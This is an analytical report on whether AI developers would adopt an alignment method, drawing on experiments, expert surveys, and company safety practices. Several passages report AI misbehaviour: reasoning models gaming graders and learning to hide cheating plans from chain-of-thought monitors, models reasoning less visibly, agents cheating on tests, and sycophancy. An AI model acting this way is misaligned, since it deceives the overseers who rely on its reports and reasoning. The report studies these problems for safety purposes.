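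To see which strategies such a race would favour, the researchers simulated a population of players who used four simple strategies and tended to imitate whoever earned more. When the maximum risk was low, always choosing Unsafe spread most. At a maximum risk of 60%, the most successful strategy was to start Unsafe and then copy the rival, and at 90% it was to start Safe and then copy the rival. The simulation matched the real players best when it included a great deal of random behaviour, so it offers a possible explanation of what they did but does not prove it.

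### Pressure without disbelief

The experiment is evidence that people will give up a safety measure they know to be effective. Players knew exactly how much danger each choice added, and on average they still chose Unsafe 58% of the time after the first round. So a developer's refusal to use an alignment method would not by itself show that it doubted the danger.

The experiment is weaker evidence about competition. Every player had a rival and every race offered the same prize, so there is no comparison group of people working alone. Some players may have chosen Unsafe only because it paid more in each round. Fernández Domingos and Han list this among their limitations and also warn against reading the regression as proof that one player's move caused the next.

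The players were also in a different position from people who run AI companies. They had a few pounds at stake, no shareholders or regulators to answer to, and about 20 minutes to finish the study. A setback harmed only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would also harm the other developers and people outside the race. That could make developers more cautious, because a disaster would be much worse, or less cautious, because most of the harm would fall on others.

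Above all, nobody in the experiment had any reason to disbelieve the risk, because players read it in the instructions and saw it on the screen, whereas a sceptical developer disputes the number. An experiment on disbelief would have to leave the danger uncertain, give the two players conflicting evidence about it, and offer both players a safety measure at various prices. If players who thought the danger negligible accepted the measure when it was free but refused it at a small cost, that would support the adoption rule. If they refused it even when it was free, lowering the alignment tax would not solve the holder's problem.

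## What developers believe about the danger, and what changes their minds

Nobody can look up the risk from advanced AI the way players in the race experiment could look up theirs, and estimates from people who work on it range from almost zero to near certainty. Surveys show how many researchers are sceptical. Public statements are a rougher guide to the views of the leaders who would decide whether to use an alignment method.

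### How many researchers are sceptical

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning, and 111 took part. Most of the people emailed had written papers for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Field defined AGI as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists.

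Forty-two percent of respondents agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, but 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. If everyone answered both questions, at least 19% must have agreed with both statements. Some of them may have been thinking of catastrophes that don't require AGI. Others may think concern is part of a researcher's job but not see the risks as urgent. A developer with that attitude could praise an alignment method for years without using it.

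The table gives the share who agreed with each of six of Field's statements, and each group's average answer on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Agreed | Academics | Industry | Safety researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 3.18 | 2.93 | 1.86 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 3.27 | 3.57 | 1.57 |
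| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 2.93 | 2.71 | 1.29 |
| Existing machine-learning approaches can produce AGI | 27% | 2.40 | 2.29 | 3.57 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.29 | 1.86 | 2.14 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe | 77% | 3.95 | 3.71 | 4.71 |

The industry column comes closest to describing developers, but its averages are consistent with a group of only 14 people, who may not have worked at frontier companies. This group was the most inclined to call catastrophic risks overstated and the least inclined to call safety work a waste of time. If the same is true of developers more widely, it helps whoever holds the alignment solution, because a developer who doubts the danger can still value safety work for ordinary reasons.

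Field found that respondents' beliefs fell into two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own and that someone could always switch them off. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control. Those with the tool view wanted AGI sooner and knew less about safety research. For example, 41% of respondents who knew little about *scalable oversight*, the study of how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI. Among those who knew the subject well or fairly well, 15% thought so.

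Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the arguments, but the link is weak. The belief that catastrophic risks are overstated had a correlation of −0.23 with familiarity with *instrumental convergence*, the idea that systems with very different goals will pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying in operation. Each therefore accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. The influence may also run the other way, since people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it.

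Field tested whether arguments change opinions by giving each respondent one of four short texts. Three were warnings about technology, and the fourth was a news article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but the warnings didn't have a clearly larger effect than the article. Only 87 people got past this stage, too few to detect a small difference between four groups.

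AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, surveys a much larger group. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026, presents the project's latest results, from answers given in December 2024. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, 1,489 people estimated the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Their median answer was 10% and their mean 18%. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives the 25th and 75th percentiles as 1% and 25%.

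In the first example of the adoption rule, a developer adopted the method only if it estimated the risk from its own system at above 1%. Roughly three-quarters of the respondents gave an estimate of at least 1%. The comparison is loose because they estimated the risk from AI in general, while the rule depends on the risk from one developer's system.

The sample may exaggerate concern, since only about a tenth of the people AI Impacts approached replied. In the 2023 survey, about 40% of respondents put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 10% or more. Paul Christiano, commenting under *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, estimated that the true share would be about 20% if worried researchers were three times as likely to respond as others. In the newer survey, half of respondents gave at least 10%, and the same correction would reduce that to a quarter. Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues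 report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that most groups responded to the 2023 survey at similar rates, but this doesn't show what the people who didn't respond believed.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to how AI Impacts framed the question in 2023, when the median answer was 5%. Low answers can also mislead, because some optimists could give a low number only because they expect someone to make developers use safeguards. A reader of Hanania's article pointed out that some optimists probably expect governments to ban or restrict dangerous systems.

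### What optimists and pessimists disagree about

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied 493 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast, whose guests include prominent AI researchers and executives. They used language models to break each guest's arguments about AI risk into premises, then paired 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with 106 pessimistic ones and looked for where each pair clashed. They separated root disagreements from those that would disappear if another disagreement were resolved.

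Beliefs about cause and effect accounted for 40% of the root disagreements, forecasts for 26%, and values for 11%. Current facts accounted for 19%, about half their share of the premises. Optimists and pessimists disagreed about where the technology is heading and whether people could control it, but mostly agreed about what AI can do now and what would be bad. The method captures only the reasons guests gave in public, which may differ from their private ones, particularly for guests with a company to promote.

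The podcast also includes a careful statement of the sceptical case, which matters because *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds hardly any scholarly work that develops that case systematically. Yann LeCun, the best-known sceptic among leading AI researchers, was Meta's chief AI scientist until he left to start his own company, a move he announced in November 2025. Field cites a 2023 post in which LeCun put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe below 1%.

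In Koçak and colleagues' reconstruction, LeCun expects superintelligence to emerge gradually, so that developers can improve safeguards along the way. He thinks breakthroughs will spread through the industry too fast for anyone to keep a decisive lead. If a hostile AI tries to manipulate people, he expects their own AI assistants to be at least as clever and to block the attempt, as a spam filter blocks junk mail. He argues that new technologies have always provoked countermeasures, and that no single move is ever decisive.

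Koçak and colleagues compare this with the view of Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. He replies that people learned to defend computers because they survived the early attacks, whereas an existential disaster allows no second attempt. The disagreement depends on how quickly AI becomes capable and whether a world full of well-behaved AI systems could recover from a serious failure.

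LeCun could accept a working alignment method without changing his position, since it would be a better safeguard. But a developer who expects to recover from any failure can put off using the method until one happens. To persuade that developer to adopt it earlier, whoever holds the method would have to show that some failures leave no time to respond.

### What the people in charge say

Few of the people in these studies can decide what a frontier developer does. Chief executives and controlling owners can, and most of those who have spoken publicly acknowledge some danger. In May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

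Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Amodei has since put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. In September 2026, Altman agreed with Amodei's call for a slowdown, according to SMARTmania. Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article adds that Altman had told his staff he was open to slowing OpenAI's development.

Elon Musk, who founded xAI, said in March 2024 that he probably agreed with the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% or 20% chance that AI would end humanity. He added that the likely benefits outweighed the danger. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in July 2025 that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would need to be rigorous about them, but he gave no probability.

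At a conference in China in November 2025, Chen Deli, a senior researcher at DeepSeek, said he was optimistic about the technology but pessimistic about its effect on society. He was worried mainly about jobs, which an alignment method would not protect. His remarks and Zuckerberg's are both consistent with believing that losing control of AI is too unlikely to matter, so Meta and DeepSeek could still be sceptical developers in the sense used here.

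Employees have given bleaker estimates. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies the risks of AI, published interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to SMARTmania, Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about one half. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more and called that level of risk absurdly high. Palisade admits that it found interviewees through its own contacts and that safety teams are overrepresented, so the interviews show that some people at these companies hold such beliefs, but not how many.

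Public statements may also exaggerate or understate what a company believes. Warning that a product is dangerous also advertises its power, and Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told Palisade's interviewers that viewers should be suspicious of her because an AI laboratory pays her. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he accused it and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of playing down how powerful their systems could become, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

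### Believing in the danger and racing anyway

Coxon said the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, yet he described both companies as racing recklessly. If he is right, they are racing for reasons other than doubt about the danger. A developer may think its rivals would build the same system anyway, or that being among the leaders lets it reduce the danger. Nanda gave a personal version of the second reason when he said he would leave Google DeepMind if he did not believe his work directly reduced the risks.

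Irving rejects the first excuse. He thinks companies overstate how much the race is a coordination problem, because any of them could stop on its own. An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks that getting companies and countries to slow down could be harder than negotiating the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War. Both can be right, because a company that could stop on its own may still be unable to make others stop.

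The adoption rule helps to separate disbelief from competitive pressure. A developer that puts its own risk at *p* should always adopt a method that cuts its chance of winning by a fraction *t* smaller than *p*. This holds however dangerous its rivals are, and even if it considers losing as bad as a disaster. If the developer puts its risk at 25%, competition could justify refusing a method only if the method removed more than a quarter of its chance of winning. If it refused a method that removed only 5% of that chance, it would either not believe its own estimate or not be weighing the outcomes as the rule assumes.

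One innocent explanation is that Amodei's 25% covers everything that might go really badly, including other companies' mistakes and deliberate misuse. The head of a company can sincerely believe that the overall risk is high but the risk from the company's own systems is low, and that leader is a sceptic when it comes to adopting an alignment method.

### The claim that alignment is nearly solved

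Some specialists have become less worried, for reasons that differ from LeCun's. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left a job in AI safety in December 2025 because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work, according to Transformer. The following month David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance of AI-caused extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. He assumed no further progress on alignment in the new estimate.

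Part of their case is about how developers now build AI. In 2019 many researchers pictured advanced AI as a system that learned by trial and error in simulated worlds, as game-playing programs did, and it was unclear how such a system would learn what people value. Language models start by learning from an enormous amount of human writing. Garriga-Alonso argues that this gives them a fairly innate understanding of human values, which further training can build on.

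He also argues that developers can fail many times and still recover, because progress has been smooth, new models take a lot of time and money to train, and no single model is likely to give its owner a decisive strategic advantage. Researchers can practise on *model organisms*, which are models they deliberately misalign to test remedies. They can also use weaker but trusted models to monitor stronger ones. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, says that basic versions of scalable oversight have worked better than he expected.

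Greenblatt still expects much of this to break down once models are far beyond human ability. Jan Leike, who now leads alignment research at Anthropic, says researchers are still working "on easy mode" because current models are not really superhuman. Evan Hubinger, also at Anthropic, agrees that the crucial problem is overseeing systems smarter than people, and that nobody has yet seen how well current methods work for this. Amodei thinks trouble is especially likely when systems become smarter than people, because they then have many more ways to hide their actions.

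The optimists' evidence is real, but it comes from systems that people can still check, so it supports using present methods on present models better than it supports keeping those methods unchanged for the next generation. Even Dalrymple's lower estimate is well above the 1% threshold in the example, so he would have good reason to want a more reliable method if it were affordable.

This optimism also weakens the idea that sceptics simply haven't heard the arguments, since Garriga-Alonso and Dalrymple know the safety literature well. A developer who trusts ordinary methods can now cite people who spent years working on the problem, and the holder of the solution would have to answer them with results on systems more capable than today's.

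Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about uncontrolled AI, thinks safe AI is possible but that companies won't build it without regulation, because they would have to make their systems millions of times safer to match the risk people accept from nuclear reactors. Greenblatt thinks political will and heavy investment in safety could reduce the risk from misalignment to 7%. On both views, developers would still have to be persuaded or required to make the effort even if the technical problem were solved.

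### An eight-week argument

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, tested whether long discussion could bring the two sides closer to agreement. In April and May 2023 it recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 who were sceptical. The concerned participants were specialists recommended by staff at the project's funder and by members of the effective altruism community. Nine of the sceptics were *superforecasters*, people with an exceptional record in forecasting competitions, and the other two were specialists.

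Over eight weeks the participants read, debated online and by video, and looked for *cruxes*, which are questions whose answers would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. By the end, each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

| Median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Before | After |
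|---|---|---|
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical group | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The estimates had hardly converged, and some had changed for reasons unrelated to the debate. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay attention after the release of GPT-4. A later journal article, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), presented the project as a study of the limits of such collaborations.

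The groups disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people, how often it would develop goals that might lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has, while the concerned group thought of the species that died out after humans arrived. The concerned group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps.

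Events before 2030 seemed unlikely to settle this disagreement. One of the questions whose answer would narrow it most was whether outside testers would find that an AI could operate by itself and resist being shut down. Even so, learning the answer would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of participants (1.2 of 22.7 percentage points).

Part of the gap came from the institute's narrow definition of catastrophe. It counted only extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, fewer than a million people remained or the world economy stayed tiny. A future in which AI took power permanently but let billions of people live would not qualify. When asked about a wider range of severe harms over the next thousand years, including large falls in population and very low well-being, the sceptics gave a median of 30% and the concerned group 40%. Some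 sceptics considered even a 1% risk of catastrophe alarming, so they might support a safety measure without accepting the other side's estimate.

Adversarial collaborations in other fields have changed more minds. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars who took part in such projects reported a change of belief, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated. Those scholars could often run an experiment together, but nobody can run one now to test forecasts about the year 2100.

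People without settled views are easier to persuade. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a talk and discussion at Harvard, after which the audience's median estimate of the risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70%. The rise was smaller among people who already knew the subject. The audience chose to attend and started at 50%, so it was very different from a sceptical developer, and it is unknown whether the effect lasted. Still, the holder may find customers and officials easier to persuade, and they could then put pressure on the developer.

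### Why the same evidence leaves people apart

Sceptics can rationally remain unconvinced by new evidence. Under Bayes' rule, a person who sees new evidence multiplies the *odds* of a claim by the *likelihood ratio*. The odds are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, and the likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

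Suppose one developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its next system will be dangerous without a new alignment method, and another puts the chance for its own system at 0.1%. Both then learn of an incident that they agree is three times as likely if such systems are dangerous as if they are not. The worried developer's odds rise from 0.25 to 0.75, a probability of 43%. The sceptic's odds rise from about 0.001 to 0.003, a probability of 0.3%. Although both gave the evidence the same weight, the gap between their estimates has grown from 19.9 percentage points to 42.6.

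| Independent incidents | Worried developer | Sceptical developer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 43% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 87% | 2.6% |
| 5 | 98% | 20% |

The sceptic needs three incidents to pass the 1% threshold and five to reach the worried developer's starting point. The incidents must be independent, because five failures with a single cause are little more informative than one. Reducing how much the method lowers a developer's chance of winning could work sooner, because in the same example the sceptic already accepts a 1% cut in that chance.

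Developers may also disagree about the likelihood ratio. A sceptical developer that trusts ordinary methods may think a contained incident is equally likely whether or not AI is dangerous, so the ratio is 1 and its estimate stays at 0.1%. If the quick repair makes the developer more confident in those methods, the ratio falls below 1 and the developer lowers its estimate. These are disagreements about causes, which Koçak and colleagues found to be the most common kind.

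Developers can keep disagreeing about the danger even if they are all rational and tell each other their estimates. Under a theorem by the economist Robert Aumann, which *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* explains, rational people must end up with the same estimate if they start with identical probabilities and have common knowledge of each other's rationality and current estimates. But developers start with different probabilities, and a company that gains from sounding either worried or calm can't easily convince a rival that its stated estimate is honest.

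People who agree on the facts can also give different probabilities. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* describes a six-sided die on which one side certainly has a star and three others might. One person who knows this could reasonably answer 1/6 if asked how confident to be that a star will come up, while another with the same information might answer 4/6 if asked whether a star could come up. A sceptic who counts only demonstrated dangers and a worrier who counts every danger that nobody has ruled out could differ in the same way.

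### Changes of mind in 2026

Evidence has challenged the belief that AGI is far away more than any other belief. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a survey in which the median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one version of the test.

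Researchers now seem to expect AGI sooner than they did, although no survey has followed the same people over time. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in early October 2026. About 22% thought AGI already existed, and another 44% expected it within five years. Nearly half expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, while 29% expected harm. If the poll is representative, sceptics who think AGI is distant may be giving way to sceptics who think it will be harmless, and the latter are no easier to persuade to use a working alignment method.

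The break-in at Hugging Face and similar incidents in the summer of 2026 further alarmed some researchers. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. In the same week, Hubinger put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%. Both had worked on the problem for years, so neither is a converted sceptic.

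Other experts still doubted the predictions of extinction. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Eric Xing, a machine learning professor with a doctorate in microbiology, argues that designing a lethal virus on a computer is far from making one. The parts have to come together in the right order and under the right conditions, and he thinks the attempt would more likely fail. News that AI agents can break into computers gives him little reason to change that estimate, because his doubt is about making the virus in a laboratory.

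Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects that the forecasts of extinction are not falsifiable. The holder of the solution could answer part of that objection without forecasting extinction, by agreeing in advance with a sceptical developer on which test results would count against ordinary methods and which against the holder's own.

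## Which safety practices AI companies have adopted

Developers' record with existing safety practices is better evidence of whether they would use an alignment solution than their statements about the danger. Four practices are useful to compare because they differ in how much they burden developers and benefit customers: training on human feedback, written specifications of how a model should behave, hiding a model's reasoning from automated graders, and frontier safety frameworks, which link dangerous capabilities to promised safeguards.

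### Training on human feedback

Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind introduced the modern form of this training in 2017 by teaching simulated robots and game-playing programs from people's comparisons of short video clips. OpenAI used it for InstructGPT, a commercial language model, in January 2022 and for ChatGPT that November. Anthropic and DeepMind described their own versions in 2022. Meta, where LeCun was chief AI scientist, used it for Llama 2 in July 2023, and Alibaba's Qwen team adopted it the same year.

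The practice took about 18 months to spread from the first commercial model to Meta, where a prominent sceptic was in charge of research. Meta adopted the training because it made a better product, so nobody had to convince the company that AI might cause a catastrophe.

AI companies adopted the safety practices whose effects customers could see. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it made the model flatter users excessively. One reviewer for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) said that alignment arguably works "too well" in some of the worst harms so far, including suicides and cyberattacks, because the model agrees with a distressed user or obeys a malicious one.

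Human feedback has also lost some of its influence over models. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper on reading models' reasoning, points out that people once wrote or judged nearly all the material that shaped a model. Reasoning models learn largely from automatic rewards for correct answers. Developers still use human feedback, but they have added a stage of training that makes models more capable and depends less on human judgement. Developers who adopt a safeguard because it is useful can come to rely on it less when they find something more useful.

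### Written behaviour specifications

A behaviour specification is a document describing how a model should act, including when instructions conflict. DeepMind trained its experimental chatbot Sparrow on 23 rules in 2022. Anthropic published a constitution for Claude in May 2023, and OpenAI published its Model Spec a year later. OpenAI released its text into the public domain in February 2025 and Anthropic did the same in January 2026, so competitors can copy either document without payment or permission.

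None of the obstacles Arrow described applies here. The information is free, and anyone can inspect it before deciding whether to use it. A specification also has some commercial value, because it lets customers tell a fault from a deliberate choice. Even so, companies differ widely in how much they explain. The Future of Life Institute calls Anthropic industry-leading in publishing specifications and system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation). It gives Anthropic a B+ for information sharing, while DeepSeek and the French company Mistral get a D−. Behaviour specifications are only one of the ten indicators behind those grades, so the grades measure this practice only loosely.

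Publishing a specification is also much easier than adopting one, which requires training the model to follow the document and testing whether it does. A sceptical developer could post OpenAI's specification on its website without changing how it trains its models.

### Keeping graders away from the reasoning

During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's work, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Reasoning models often find ways to score well without doing the task. In March 2025 OpenAI explained that people cannot catch every case by hand because nobody can realistically review more than 10,000 lines of complex code written by a better programmer. A monitor that reads the model's chain of thought can often catch what human reviewers miss.

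OpenAI's experiments showed that if the grader also reads the chain of thought and marks the model down for planning to cheat, the model can learn to leave the plan out and cheat anyway. A developer who wants such plans to stay visible has to stop graders from seeing the reasoning at all.

A developer that chooses not to grade its models' reasoning gives up some benefits, and its customers notice no improvement in return. According to *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025), grading the reasoning can improve performance and suppress some bad behaviour. It can also make the reasoning presentable to users, and a company may face legal pressure not to display incriminating thoughts.

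The idea spread quickly among people who already worried about AI. In July 2025, Fortune (2025) reported, 40 researchers signed the position paper on chains of thought. They included staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, and Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI. The signatories asked developers to consider how their decisions affect the readability of models' reasoning. A month later, OpenAI confirmed in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that it had put no direct pressure on the reasoning of its two open-weight models. It also warned companies that build products on the models not to show users the reasoning without filtering it, so part of the work created by this practice falls to those companies.

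Other companies were slower to say whether they trained against the chain of thought. Google DeepMind and xAI had not said so that autumn. Anthropic did not address the question in its otherwise detailed report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but did in its next report.

The companies that tried to follow the rule broke it by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes how a technical error exposed the chain of thought (CoT) to the reward in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error had affected the earlier models Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic had already found a separate error of the same type that affected fewer than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6. For Opus 4, the company apparently had not decided whether to avoid training against the CoT.

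Checking would have been cheap. Redwood suggests that someone who knew what to look for could have read 100 random samples of what the grader received. If 8% of samples are faulty and the samples are independent, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.98%

For the smaller error, the same check would succeed at most about 1% of the time. Redwood guesses that it would have taken one person a few hours to notice the larger problem and a couple of weeks to build a fairly reliable safeguard. It adds that Anthropic did not rely much on readable reasoning in its safety case, so this was not one of the company's priorities and may not represent its safety work in general.

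Redwood Research praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the mistake of letting graders see models' reasoning during training. OpenAI then found, with a new automated detector, that this had happened in some training runs for several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. The company found no clear loss of readability in the reasoning but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood's outside review, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, mostly agreed with that analysis.

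A developer can also follow the rule and still lose the readable reasoning it was meant to protect. In *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, Constantin (2026) reports that safety researchers think OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text. OpenAI's chief scientist had co-written the 2025 paper, which asked developers to report this sort of change, so ignorance of the argument for readable reasoning can't explain the result.

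Of the four practices, this one is most like the method in the scenario, because it has a drawback, protects against a danger that customers do not see, and works only if engineers apply it everywhere. Companies that believed in it still left it out of some training runs without noticing. Ruthenis worried that engineers would skip a safeguard they thought pointless, but a large organisation can evidently also skip one it wants by accident.

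### Frontier safety frameworks

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul that same month, sixteen companies promised to publish such frameworks, and four more joined them later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve published frameworks by December 2025, including those of Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia.

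Safety frameworks don't give customers a better product, yet within about two years they spread to companies whose leaders rarely talk about catastrophe. The main cause seems to have been a public promise with a deadline, and legal duties in Europe and the United States later added pressure. Mistral and Z.ai, a Chinese developer then called Zhipu, both signed the promise in Seoul, but the Future of Life Institute found that neither had published a framework by the summer of 2026. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud had none either.

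Some of the published frameworks commit their companies to little. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) listed xAI's framework as substantially implemented, based on the company's own survey answers. The following summer, the institute's reviewers found that nothing in xAI's procedures linked a breached threshold to a decision about releasing a model, which made the thresholds "effectively non-binding". They also criticised stronger companies, noting that OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group, that Google DeepMind has not made clear who can stop a release, and that Meta does not disclose its thresholds.

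Many of these companies have announced a practice without adopting it under the strict definition of adoption. A framework is easy to copy because outsiders can check whether the document exists but usually cannot check whether anyone follows it.

| Practice | Early adopters | How far it spread | What the developer gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on human feedback | OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind | Across the industry, including Meta and Alibaba | A product that people prefer |
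| Behaviour specifications | DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI | Unevenly, though the best-known texts are free | Clearer expectations among customers |
| Keeping graders away from reasoning | OpenAI | To Anthropic, with lapses at both | An early warning of misbehaviour |
| Frontier safety frameworks | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | Twelve companies by late 2025 | A good reputation and readiness for regulation |

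### How developers compare

The *AI Safety Index* is the broadest independent comparison of these companies. For the summer 2026 edition, the institute gathered evidence available up to 3 June on 37 indicators. Seven outside experts then gave the companies letter grades in six areas. Each expert graded only the areas they knew and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades within each area, then averaged the six results. On its scale, 4.0 is an A, 2.0 is a C and 0 is an F.

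The table compares the overall scores with those in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (December 2025) and adds the summer grades for two of the six areas. *Existential safety* covers a company's plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human ability.

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | B− | D+ |
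| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | C− | F |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | D− | F |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | not graded | 0.33 | F | F |

The leaders' grades barely changed, while the average grade of the other five companies graded in both editions fell from 1.08 to 0.84. If good practice were steadily spreading from the leaders to the others, the gap should have narrowed. Small changes mean little, however, because the institute added two indicators and a new reviewer between the editions.

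The scores also fit poorly with what the companies' leaders say they believe. Elon Musk has said that AI might end humanity, but the reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. Although Mark Zuckerberg has sounded less worried, Meta improved more than any other company, and its new framework includes provisions on loss of control. Two companies are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest that a leader's stated fear poorly predicts what the company does.

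The index relies mainly on public documents, so a company that works carefully in private can score badly, and the institute cannot verify what companies claim. Four of the nine companies did not answer its survey, and answering is one of the indicators. Another is whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence, a cause the institute campaigns for. Mistral told AFP that the assessment does not suit its approach of releasing models for anyone to download, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. That objection has some merit for indicators about controlling a deployed model, but releasing models openly does not make it harder to publish a safety framework.

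Tests of the models themselves give a different ranking. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* summarises results for leading models that the AI safety company Gray Swan began publishing in December 2026. One test used 25 scenarios to measure how often models acting as agents cheated to score well. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and two recent Anthropic models 4.1%. The rate was 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

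Google DeepMind ranks third on the index, so good documents did not guarantee good behaviour in Flash, one of its faster, cheaper models. The company's flagship, Gemini 4 Argon, though, did best of all at resisting malicious instructions hidden in what it read. Users notice cheating, and at least two developers have evidently found ways to make it rare, while their rivals were selling models that cheated more than half the time. Either the rivals could not copy the fix, or their customers did not mind the cheating enough to make them try.

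### Promises that became conditional

Early safety frameworks included promises to stop if safeguards fell behind capabilities. The third version of Anthropic's framework, which took effect in February 2026, dropped the company's pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic now promises only to consider a pause, depending on what competitors do. OpenAI made a similar change in April 2025, allowing itself to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protection. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and make sure that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

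The index's reviewers found that Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened earlier commitments to pause. One reviewer argued that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks everywhere. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have built a lasting replacement.

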